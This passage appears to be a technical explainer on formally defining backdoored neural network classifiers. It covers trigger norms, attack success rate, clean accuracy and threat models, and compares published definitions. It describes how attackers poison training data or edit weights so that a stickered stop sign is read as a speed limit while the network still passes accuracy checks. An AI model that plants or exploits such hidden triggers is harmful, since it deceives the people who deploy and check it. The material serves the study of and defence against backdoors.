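# Formal definitions of backdoored neural networks: trigger bounds, attack success and clean accuracy

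## Backdoors, poisoned data and how the size of a trigger is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden response that an attacker has planted. The network behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017 and has dealt mostly with image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into classes. Backdoors are a practical concern because people who build classifiers often gather training data from sources they cannot vouch for, hand the training to a contractor, or download a finished network. They usually check a network by measuring its accuracy on a held-out set of examples, and a backdoored network passes this check because the set contains no triggers.

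Researchers have also tried to prove things about backdoors, for instance that a given network has none. Such a proof needs a more exact definition than the everyday description above.

### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that later surveys keep repeating. They used 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the training images of stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. They then trained a standard sign-detection network on the altered dataset. It recognised ordinary signs about as well as a network trained without the altered images, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits.

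This example illustrates nearly all the vocabulary of the field. The network is a *classifier* f, which assigns one of K classes (here three) to an input x. Clean inputs come with correct labels y, and D is the distribution of such pairs (x, y). The yellow square is the trigger, and the *trigger function* τ maps a clean image x to its stickered version τ(x). Stop signs are the *source class*, whose images the attacker wants the network to misclassify, and S is the set of all source classes. Speed limit is the *target class* t, which is not in S.

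Two rates measure the result. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the probability that f assigns t to a triggered input from a source class. *Clean accuracy* is the probability that f classifies an input without the trigger correctly. The attacker needs both to be high, because a user who sees poor clean accuracy will throw the network away. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers:

| Network | ASR on stop signs | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
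|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | not reported | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb picture | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower picture | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The flower network's average clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the network without a backdoor. But the last column shows that the bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class, and a user who checked accuracy class by class might well have noticed.

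The missing figure in the first row also matters because a sticker can confuse a network that nobody has tampered with. In a companion experiment with the yellow square, the clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried the sticker, so the backdoor may not have caused some of the misreadings. To account for this, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures both rates on the backdoored network and on a clean counterpart, with the same triggered test images.

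Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that the attack can work outside a dataset, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

A backdoor can have several source classes or several targets. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call the stop-sign kind class-specific and note that most attacks are class-agnostic: the trigger sends inputs of any class to t, so S contains every class except t. Gu and colleagues also trained a handwritten-digit classifier that labelled a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on, for more than 99% of triggered images. A definition with a fixed target class t excludes this network.

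### How the backdoor gets in

The most studied way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use a threat model in which the attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but not the training process or the finished model. The *dirty-label* version of the attack has four steps.

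1. The attacker picks t and τ and takes some examples from the source classes.
2. The attacker applies τ to them, changes their labels to t and gets them into the training set, of which they make up a fraction q.
3. The victim, who knows nothing of this, trains f in the normal way.
4. Later, someone applies τ to a new input, and f assigns it to t.

Step 3 works because training adjusts f in whatever way reduces error on the examples supplied. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" is easier to fit from the sticker than from the sign's shape and colour. Most training examples are still clean, and they keep f accurate on everything else. Older poisoning attacks aimed to lower accuracy on all inputs, so a test on held-out data exposes them.

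Papers measure the *poison fraction* q differently, so comparing them takes a little care. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set, poison included. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies of a fraction p of the original set, which gives q = p/(1 + p), so a p of 10% is a q of about 9.1%. Guo and colleagues also track the share of poison within a single class, which can be far larger. With ten equal classes and a q of 1%, if all the poison is relabelled as t, roughly 9% of the examples labelled t are poison.

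Dirty labels are wrong, so inspecting the training data can expose them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the full set by how badly each label fitted its image. A person who looked through the 300 worst-fitting images would have found about 20 of the poisoned ones, visibly mislabelled.

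*Clean-label* poisoning avoids this by altering only images that belong to t and leaving their correct labels in place. Pasting a trigger on such images is not enough. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class passed 50% ASR even at a 25% poisoning rate, because the network could learn those images from their real content without the trigger. The attack began to work once they also perturbed the images slightly to make their real content harder to learn from. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally need more poison and reach lower success rates than attacks without this restriction.

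*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) reports a clean-label attack related to the stop-sign case. The target class of its traffic-sign classifier was the 50 speed-limit sign, and the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The classifier assigned several other kinds of sign to the target class with high probability, but in many cases only when the pattern was rather strong at test time. The trigger used in training can therefore differ from the one that activates the backdoor, so a definition has to specify which one it limits.

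In the original *BadNets* setting, the attacker has much more power than one who can only poison the training data. The user sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, the attacker, who may freely change the data, the training settings or the returned weights. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on a validation set the attacker does not see reaches some level a\*.

In a variant of the attack, the user downloads a backdoored network and adapts it to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for classifying US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weaker form. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a counterpart without the backdoor. The attack was designed only to cause errors, with no target class.

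Finally, an attacker with access to the weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which the attacker flips bits in the memory of a machine already running the network, so an inspection before deployment cannot catch the change.

| Threat model | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | What the defender can examine |
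|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poisoning | A fraction q of the examples, with their labels | The poisoned examples; often also the network design and training method | Training set, finished network, incoming inputs |
| Clean-label poisoning | A fraction q of the inputs, labels left correct | The same | The same, but the labels look right |
| Control of training | Data, training procedure, weights | Everything except the user's private validation data | Finished network (sometimes only its outputs), incoming inputs |
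| Direct change to weights | Weights of a finished network | The weights, not necessarily the data | Finished network and incoming inputs; the training data may be spotless |

A guarantee applies only to attackers with the kind of control it assumes, which is listed in the second column of this table. For example, a theorem that assumes the attacker controls at most 1% of the training data does not cover a contractor who edits the weights. Assumptions about the defender's data also vary. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, assumes throughout that the defender has some data known to be clean, while Chen and colleagues designed their method for defenders who have none.

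### Norms and adversarial examples

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Write δ = τ(x) − x for the change that the trigger makes, with coordinates δᵢ. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- ℓ0: the number of coordinates that change at all, that is, with δᵢ ≠ 0.
- ℓ1: the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- ℓ2: the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σδᵢ²).
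- ℓ∞: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the number of changes the same, but it is usually called one. The *trigger radius* r is the largest change the definition allows, so ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ r for every x, in a stated norm. The norm matters because a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal and a faint pattern changes all of them a little, so each can be small in one norm and large in another. These norms measure a trigger's size in the image rather than its physical size. Gu and colleagues scaled their sticker with the sign, so the same yellow square covers more pixels in a close view than in a distant one.

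Backdoor research took norm bounds from work on *adversarial examples*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines these as samples whose classification an adversary can change to a class of the adversary's choice, often with only minimal perturbation. The attack happens at test time. In *BadNets*, the journal version of the stop-sign paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues explain that adversarial perturbations assume an honestly trained network, whereas backdoors assume a maliciously trained one. Other researchers have also used stickers to make honestly trained networks misread stop signs, but they had to search for patterns that worked, while a backdoor attacker can choose the sticker freely.

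Telling a backdoor from a weakness in a clean network is easy for someone who knows how the network was made, but much harder from behaviour alone. An adversary can sometimes find one perturbation that fools a clean network on most images, which Gao and colleagues call a "ghost" backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) describes a similar case in a simplified mathematical model, in which ASR can approach 100% with no poisoning if the clean classifier already responds to a trigger in the right direction. The paper adds that "this is not a backdoor". That seems a sensible use of the word, but it depends on the network's history, which someone with only the finished weights does not have.

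### Why an informal description is too weak

One working trigger is enough to refute the claim that a network has no backdoor, but proving the claim requires ruling out every trigger. Both require first defining which changes to the input count as triggers and how often they must succeed.

If nothing limits the size of the change, τ may replace the whole picture of the stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign. Any competent classifier will label the result a speed limit, so every good classifier has a "backdoor" with an ASR near 100%. Gu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the backdoored network to answer differently from an honestly trained one on triggered inputs. But a defender with a single suspect network usually has no honestly trained network to compare it with.

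Their formal condition is also too strict for their own example. It requires the attacker's label on *every* triggered input, but the yellow-square network failed to give that label on almost one in ten stop signs with the trigger. The most famous backdoor in the literature therefore doesn't meet the definition, read literally. Chen and colleagues require the poisoned network to agree with the unpoisoned one on every input without a trigger. The *BadNets* networks don't meet that condition either, because their accuracies on such inputs differ.

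Presumably nobody means these conditions literally, and readers fill in "nearly always" and "about as accurate". But whether a network counts as backdoored then depends on the numbers they choose. Let a be the minimum ASR and c the minimum clean accuracy. With a = 90% and c = 89%, the yellow-square and flower networks are backdoored and the bomb network is not, because its clean accuracy is too low. All three qualify if c is lowered to 87%, but none does if a is raised to 95%. Without a minimum clean accuracy, a broken network that labels everything a speed limit would also qualify, because its ASR is 100%.

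Fixing r, a and c makes it possible to prove that a network f has no backdoor of a given size. Suppose someone shows that, for every source-class input x, f gives the same answer on x and on everything within distance ε of x. Then no trigger with r ≤ ε changes any of those answers, so the ASR cannot exceed the rate at which f already mistakes clean source inputs for t. If that rate is below a, the network has no backdoor of that size. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes the same point from the attacker's side. It includes a distance bound in its definition of a trigger and notes that such a trigger cannot exist in a network that is robust to all changes of that size.

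## What a complete definition of a backdoored classifier contains

Besides r, a and c, a complete definition must fix the source classes S, the target class t, and the set of trigger functions that the attacker may use. Call this set 𝒯. It might contain, for example, every function that adds one fixed pattern to an image. A classifier f is *backdoored for (S, t, r, a, c)* if t is not in S and 𝒯 contains a trigger function τ for which all of these hold:

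- ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ r for every input x, so the trigger is small.
- Pr[f(τ(x)) = t | y ∈ S] ≥ a, so the trigger usually works on the source classes.
- Pr[f(x) = y] ≥ c, so f is accurate on clean inputs.

Both probabilities refer to a random pair (x, y) from the clean distribution D, and the vertical bar means "given that".

This full definition combines parts of several published ones, none of which has every part. The closest is in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026). Its trigger is a single pattern added to every image, with no coordinate larger than a small δ (an ℓ∞ bound). It also sets a minimum success rate and a maximum error on clean inputs, but has no set of source classes. *Silent Killer* (2023), which presents a clean-label attack, specifies a source class, a target class and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. It sets no threshold for success rate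 or clean error, and requires only that performance on clean samples be "close to" that of a model trained on clean data.

### How published definitions differ

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) allows any number of source classes from one to K − 1, excluding t. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the true class differ from t, so S is in effect every class except t. Turner and colleagues do the same when they compute the ASR.

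The choice of S can determine whether a network counts as backdoored. For example, suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a trigger sends every image of one class to t but has no effect on the other eight non-target classes. The ASR is 100% if S contains only the affected class, but about 11% if S contains all nine non-target classes. In the second case, the network counts as clean at any sensible a.

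Some backdoors, like the one in the *BadNets* digit classifier, have several targets. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases with a map η from the true class y to the label the attacker wants, so the attack succeeds when f(τ(x)) = η(y). Replacing t with η(y) would extend the full definition to these cases.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a secret backdoor to let a network's owner prove that a copy is theirs. It defines a backdoor as a pair (T, T_L), where T is a set of inputs called the trigger set and T_L assigns a wrong label to each of them. The definition uses no source classes, target class or trigger function. A network is backdoored if it misclassifies at most a share ε of the inputs outside T and departs from T_L on at most a share ε of the inputs in T. Because both conditions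 use the same ε, the definition cannot set separate thresholds, such as 90% attack success and 99% clean accuracy.

Limits on the trigger vary even more. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* illustrates its distance bound with Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern p into the image: τ(x) = (1 − α)x + αp. The change is α(p − x), so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than α. Other attacks warp the image slightly, and it is not always possible to state a bound on the changes they make. The full definition can include such a trigger only if someone first works out how much it changes the pixel values.

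*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) sets no limit on the trigger, because the goal was a detector that assumes as little as possible about a trigger's size, shape and position. That is reasonable for a detector, which can be tested on the triggers people try. It is much less useful for proving that a network has no backdoor, since an unlimited trigger can replace the whole image.

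In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) limit the trigger by its effect on the true label. Their "patch function" may be visible, but it must leave the correct label of the input unchanged, either always or with probability at least 1 − β. Pasting a speed-limit sign over a stop sign violates this condition. A norm bound can guarantee the condition if every clean input lies at least γ from the boundary where the true label changes, since adding a pattern with norm less than γ then leaves the label unchanged. Nobody can write down the true labelling function for photographs, which is probably why so many definitions use a norm instead.

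In the full definition, τ is the trigger used at test time. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) uses separate symbols for the training and test-time triggers, τ_train and τ_test, and allows only τ_train to change an example's label.

The two rates appear in some papers as exact requirements. Corallo and colleagues write f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = t, as if neither condition had exceptions, though they go on to describe a successful attack as one that maximises the success rate. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes both rates as probabilities and sets no minimum for either. Fu and colleagues give each condition its own tolerance. If F is the honestly trained network and F_b the suspect one, they require

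Pr[F_b(x) = y] ≥ Pr[F(x) = y] − ε₁ and Pr[F_b(τ(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε₂.

The user in Choudhary and colleagues' scenario has no trained F to compare with. They instead require an error of at most ε + c′, where ε bounds the error of a well-trained classifier and c′ (c in their notation) is extra error small enough to escape notice. Clean accuracy must therefore be at least 1 − ε − c′, which the user can check.

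| Definition | Source classes | Target | Limit on the trigger | Minimum success | Clean behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | None | A wrong label for each input in T | None; a set of inputs replaces τ | 1 − ε | Accuracy at least 1 − ε |
| Chen and colleagues | One | One | None | Every triggered input | Same answers as the unpoisoned network |
| Xiang and colleagues | One or more | One | None fixed; they search for the smallest pattern that works | A share π of the source class | "Should not be degraded" |
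| Fu and colleagues | None | One or more | None | 1 − ε₂ | Within ε₁ of an honest network |
| Manoj and Blum | The class other than t, out of two | One | True label unchanged | 1 − ε_adv | Low error, given enough clean data |
| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | None | One | Distance at most ε₁ | 1 − ε₂ | No condition |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Every class except t | One | One added pattern, ℓ∞ at most δ | 1 − ε_atk | Error at most ε + c′ |

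### One trigger function for all inputs

The full definition asks for one τ that works across inputs. This is easy to misread as one fixed *pattern*, but a function may change each input differently. If 𝒯 contains every function, the attacker can pick the best change for each x separately, and the highest possible ASR is

Pr[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r has f(x′) = t | y ∈ S].

This is the share of source inputs that have an adversarial example for t within distance r. So if 𝒯 is unrestricted, an accurate network is backdoored exactly when enough of its source inputs have such an example.

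If 𝒯 contains only functions of the form τ(x) = x + v, with the same v for every input, one pattern has to work on most source inputs. Suppose the source inputs are −1 and 1, equally common, f assigns t to any number at least 2 away from zero, and r = 1. A function that shifts each input separately can move 1 to 2 and −1 to −2, for an ASR of 100%. A fixed shift can move only one of them far enough, so its ASR is at most 50%. At a = 90%, the network is therefore backdoored if 𝒯 allows different shifts for different inputs, but not if it allows only fixed shifts.

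Xiang and colleagues detect backdoors by measuring how large a pattern must be to change a network's predictions. They start from an earlier observation that, in networks trained on clean data, a single pattern that moves every image of class s to class t has to be much larger than a change that moves just one image. In a backdoored network, a small pattern moves most images of the source class to the target class. So for each pair (s, t), they search for the smallest pattern v that moves at least a share π of the clean images of s to t, and they treat the pair as suspect if that pattern is unusually small.

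### A trigger chosen before or after the network

A poisoning attacker chooses τ before training. Anyone who knows τ can check for the backdoor by applying τ to test images and counting how many f assigns to t. A defender who does not know τ has to consider every member of 𝒯, which is why the full definition includes "some τ".

Testing a network with only the known trigger τ can give a different result from testing it with every trigger in 𝒯. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, defences cut the original trigger's ASR to chance level, but alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. These networks still count as backdoored if 𝒯 includes the alternatives, even though a test with the original τ would find no backdoor. However, the search for alternatives adjusted the change to each image separately, so the result doesn't show that another fixed pattern would have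 worked.

A definition can also become trivial if someone may choose the trigger after seeing the network. For any network that makes mistakes, they could choose T to be the set of inputs it gets wrong and T_L to be the wrong answers it gives. The network then makes no errors outside T and agrees with T_L everywhere inside T. If the order of these choices is ignored, every imperfect classifier therefore satisfies Adi and colleagues' two inequalities and counts as backdoored. Adi and colleagues avoid this because their backdooring algorithm takes T and T_L as inputs, so both exist before the backdoored network does.

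The bounds on τ in the full definition serve a similar purpose. They allow the search for a trigger to happen after training, but limit which triggers it may find.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines a game that fixes the order of choices. The game starts with the original function f. The trigger x\*, which is a whole input rather than a change to one, is then drawn at random. Next, the attacker chooses a second function f\*, which must agree with f almost everywhere but differ from it at x\*. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which.

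The random draw between the two functions is the game's "key symmetry-breaking assumption". If the attacker could choose f, f\* and x\* together, they could swap the names of the two functions, and nothing in the functions would show which was the original. This game has no source classes and no trigger radius, so a result about it does not directly apply to backdoors triggered by stickers on stop signs.

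### A property of the network or of the process that made it

The full definition concerns a single finished network and the distribution D. If two networks give the same answer on every input, either both are backdoored or neither is, regardless of how they were made.

Other definitions concern how the backdoor is created. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who can alter a fraction α of a training set. The attack is effective if training on the altered set makes models vulnerable to the trigger, and imperceptible if it does not significantly change their performance on clean inputs. Under this definition, a dataset can contain a backdoor before any network is trained on it.

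Manoj and Blum put a probability on the process. Their attacker succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random clean training set, a learner that minimises training error ends up with a classifier whose ASR is at least 1 − ε_adv. They also require some available classifier to fit the clean and poisoned examples without error. Their success condition has no threshold for clean accuracy, because with enough clean training data low error on new clean inputs follows. (Their theorems about when such attacks exist are a separate matter.)

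A guarantee about the process does not establish whether a particular network is backdoored. With δ = 1%, up to one clean training set in a hundred may lead to a network on which the trigger falls short of the required attack success. A network can also meet the full definition without any poisoned data, since the attacker may have edited its weights or its weakness may be an accident.

Some researchers also compare the model with one trained on clean data. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* requires a poisoned model to behave differently from the clean one on triggered data. This excludes a trigger that would cause the same errors in any network trained for the task. But whether a model counts as backdoored then depends on which clean model it is compared with, and two training runs on clean data can produce different models.

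Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier clean if it does its task and is not susceptible to an "attacker-planted" trigger, which makes cleanness depend on how the classifier was made. But they also describe the condition as purely behavioural, so any classifier that makes the same predictions as a clean one on every input is also clean.

These statements can conflict. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger in one network, and an honest training run happens to produce another with identical predictions. The honestly trained network is clean because nobody planted anything in it, so the attacked network must also be clean because its predictions are the same. Dropping "attacker-planted" removes the conflict, but then some honestly trained networks count as backdoored. That seems hard to avoid in a proof about a network of unknown origin.

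### Why a proof at one setting covers others

The full definition is *monotone*, meaning that a network backdoored at some setting stays backdoored when r goes up, a goes down or c goes down. Without this property, a guarantee might hold only for triggers of exactly one size and one success rate, which would be of little use.

The proof takes a few lines. Keep f, D, S, t, 𝒯 and the norm fixed, and let r′ ≥ r, a′ ≤ a and c′ ≤ c. Suppose f is backdoored for (S, t, r, a, c). Then some τ in 𝒯 satisfies all three conditions, and the same τ satisfies the looser ones:

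- ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ r ≤ r′ for every x.
- Pr[f(τ(x)) = t | y ∈ S] ≥ a ≥ a′.
- Pr[f(x) = y] ≥ c ≥ c′.

So f is backdoored for (S, t, r′, a′, c′).

Equivalently, if f has no backdoor at the looser setting, it has none at the stricter one. A proof that no trigger of size up to 0.1 reaches an ASR of 50% also rules out a trigger of size 0.05 that reaches 90%. It does not rule out a trigger of size 0.2, or one of size 0.1 that works 40% of the time. A claim that f has no backdoor is therefore stronger when r is large and a is small. Someone demonstrating an attack wants a small trigger with a high success rate, because that is more impressive.

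If a definition requires clean accuracy of at least c, a network can count as not backdoored only because it is a bad classifier. For example, a network with 50% clean accuracy is not backdoored at c = 90%, even if its triggers work perfectly. The strongest claim that a network has no backdoor sets c = 0, which removes the accuracy condition.

Changing S has a less simple effect. As the ten-class example showed, a trigger can have a high ASR on one source class but a low average ASR over all nine. For a given τ, the ASR over S is the average of the ASRs of the classes in S, weighted by how common they are. If this average is at least a, at least one class has an ASR of at least a. So any network that is backdoored for S is also backdoored for some single class in S, with the same trigger.

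A proof that covers each source class separately therefore covers every possible S. With ten classes and an unknown target, this requires checking 90 pairs (s, t) instead of 5,110 combinations of a target and a set of source classes. Xiang and colleagues search over the same pairs. Ruling out backdoors only for the largest S gives little assurance against a trigger aimed at stop signs alone.

Monotonicity concerns a single trained network. Raising r permits larger triggers while still permitting all the smaller ones, so monotonicity holds, though it would fail if the definition required triggers of size *exactly* r. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) does not contradict this, because it compares networks trained with different trigger strengths. It finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in a mathematical model of poisoned linear classifiers, and reports similar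 behaviour in experiments with a deep network. It attributes this to the effect of very strong triggers on the training loss, which changes the trained network.

### The same network at different settings

Fu and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier on German traffic signs, using a photographic filter called Gotham as the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 94.70% and its ASR was 90.26%. If these measurements are the true rates and r is large enough to permit the filter, the network is backdoored at a = 90% and c = 94%. Raising c to 95% means the network does not meet the definition with any trigger, because clean accuracy does not depend on τ.

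Raising a to 95% instead makes the answer less definite. The Gotham filter no longer meets the threshold, but another permitted trigger might, and testing only the Gotham filter can't rule that out.

An invented classifier, simple enough to check against every trigger, shows the role of r. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The true class depends only on x₁, which is spread evenly between −2 and 0 for the source class and between 0 and 2 for the target class t. The value of x₂ is 0 unless a trigger changes it. The backdoored network assigns t when x₁ + 9x₂ > 0, and a network without a backdoor assigns t when x₁ > 0. These rules are identical when x₂ is 0, so both networks have a clean accuracy of 100%.

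Let the trigger change each coordinate by at most r. Adding r to both coordinates is the attacker's best change against the backdoored network for every source input, so choosing a separate change for each input would not help. The backdoored network then assigns t whenever x₁ > −10r, which covers a share 5r of the source inputs, up to 100%. For the honest network, the share is r/2.

| Trigger radius r | Highest ASR, backdoored network | Highest ASR, honest network |
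|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.18 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 10% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 90% |

At a = 90%, the backdoored network does not meet the definition at r = 0.1 but does at r = 0.2. The negative result at r = 0.1 is conclusive because the calculation covers every permitted trigger.

In the last row, r = 1.8 is so large that the honest network also qualifies as backdoored, even though its answers match the true labels everywhere. The trigger works on this network only by moving source inputs across the true class boundary. Manoj and Blum's requirement that a trigger preserve the true label would exclude this case, because a fixed pattern could then change only x₂. The honest network's ASR would be zero at every r, while the backdoored network's would still be 90% at r = 0.2.

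## The trigger function and the bound on its size

The trigger radius r limits how much τ may change an image, but for some kinds of trigger, the formula does not directly give a limit. Four kinds are common in attacks on image classifiers. The formulas below assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

An *additive* trigger adds the same pattern v to every image: τ(x) = clip(x + v). Clipping moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of that range. This never makes the change to a value larger, so ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ ‖v‖ for every image x, whichever norm is used.

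A *patch* overwrites part of the image. Let p be a pattern and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Then τ(x) = (1 − m)x + mp, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair of glasses as the patch on a photograph of a face.

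*Blending*, as in the Blend attack, uses the same mask value λ everywhere, so τ(x) = (1 − λ)x + λp. Chen, Liu and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into faces. They also combined the two methods by blending glasses into the training images at λ = 0.2 and using them at full strength at test time. In that attack, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 holds for the training images but not for τ.

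*Warping* moves the content of the image without adding anything. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a fixed field M that assigns a small displacement to each pixel. The new value at position (i, j) is the old value at position (i, j) + M(i, j), interpolated from neighbouring pixels if that position falls between them. To get a smooth field, Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid (4 × 4 in their experiments), scale them to a chosen strength s and interpolate between them.

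The first three formulas give a bound that holds for every image, but warping does not, because its effect depends on the image. For example, a warp that shifts a 32×32 image sideways by half a pixel leaves a plain grey image unchanged. The same warp turns an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, almost entirely grey. Nearly every value changes by 0.5, and the ℓ2 change is about 27. A useful bound on warping therefore needs an assumption about the images. If neighbouring pixels never differ by more than g, for instance, this shift changes no value by more than g/2, except at the image's edges.

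### Which trigger is smaller depends on the norm

A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A 3×3 patch changes at most 27 of them, each by at most 1, so the ℓ2 size of the change is at most √27. Blending at λ = 0.1 can change all 3,072 values, each by at most 0.1, so the ℓ2 size of the change is at most 0.1 × √3,072.

| Largest possible change | 3×3 patch | Blending at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
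| ℓ0 | 27 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | 27 | 307 |
| ℓ2 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 permits the blending but rules out almost every visible patch, while an ℓ0 limit of 27 permits every 3×3 patch but rules out the blending. A 3×3 patch and the blending have nearly the same maximum size in ℓ2. In general, a square patch w pixels wide on an image W pixels wide has the same maximum ℓ2 size as blending at λ = w/W.

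Two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, also show that which trigger is smaller can depend on the norm. One trigger changed four pixels, in one colour channel each, by about 0.3. The other was a faint chessboard over the whole image that changed each affected value by about 0.005. The chessboard is therefore smaller in ℓ∞, and it is also smaller in ℓ2 (0.2 against 0.6), but it is larger in ℓ1 (about 7.8 against 1.2). Both attacks had an average ASR of about 97% to 98% over 25 networks each.

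A trigger's ℓ2 size also depends on image resolution. Blending at λ = 0.1 has a maximum ℓ2 size of 5.5 on a 32×32 image and 38.8 on a 224×224 one, although its ℓ∞ size is 0.1 on both. An ℓ2 radius from a paper on small images therefore needs rescaling for large ones.

### Bounds that allow exceptions

The full definition requires ‖τ(x) − x‖ ≤ r for every x. A weaker definition could require the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − β, or require only that the average change be at most r.

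A trigger can have a small average change even if it changes some images completely. No change to a 32×32 colour image has an ℓ2 size above √3,072, or about 55.4. So a trigger that replaces one image in ten with a completely different picture, and leaves the other nine unchanged, has an average change of at most 5.5. By that measure it is no larger than blending at λ = 0.1.

A proof about changes within r still limits the ASR of a trigger that exceeds r on some images. Suppose that at most a share a₀ of source images have any change within r that sends them to t. If the trigger exceeds r on a share β of source images, its ASR is at most a₀ + β, because it could succeed on all of those images. If the trigger's average change over source images is b, then β is at most b/r. With a₀ = 5%, r = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the ASR is at most 5% + 20% = 25%.

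These shares have to be fractions of the source images. With 50 equally common classes, stop signs make up 2% of all images, so an allowance of 2% over *all* images is enough to exempt every stop sign.

For warping, a bound with exceptions may be the best available. Measuring how much a given warp changes a sample of photographs supports a claim about most images from D, but not about every possible x.

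### Limits on shape and on the true label

Some definitions restrict the shape of a patch but leave its colours free, which is narrower than an ℓ0 limit. A 3×3 square fits into a 32×32 image in 900 positions, whereas there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine pixels that need not be adjacent. A proof about squares therefore has far fewer cases to cover, and some methods for verifying trained networks use this.

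However, the proof does not cover triggers of other shapes. Xiang and colleagues make a similar criticism of TABOR, a detector that assumes a small, compact trigger in one of the four corners of the image. Their method makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or position.

Manoj and Blum require a trigger to preserve the true label, but this does not limit the trigger's size. The version that allows exceptions with probability β is weaker than the strict one even when β = 0, because the trigger may still change the labels of inputs that have probability zero under D.

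An added pattern meets the requirement on clean inputs if its norm is below the *margin* γ, the smallest distance from any clean input to the true class boundary. The reason is easiest to see when there are two classes and the true label is the sign of a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the input's coordinates:

1. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖. With margin γ, |⟨w, x⟩| ≥ γ‖w‖ for every clean x.
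2. Adding a pattern η changes the sum by ⟨w, η⟩, whose size is at most ‖w‖‖η‖.
3. If ‖η‖ < γ, this change is smaller than γ‖w‖, and so smaller than |⟨w, x⟩|.
4. The sum therefore keeps its sign, and the true label stays the same.

A pattern η with a norm above γ can also preserve every label, and it does so at any size if ⟨w, η⟩ = 0. Changes to x₂ in the invented two-coordinate classifier meet this condition. The norm argument doesn't cover them, because clean inputs come arbitrarily close to the boundary at x₁ = 0 and the margin is therefore zero.

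### How Neural Cleanse uses the size of a trigger

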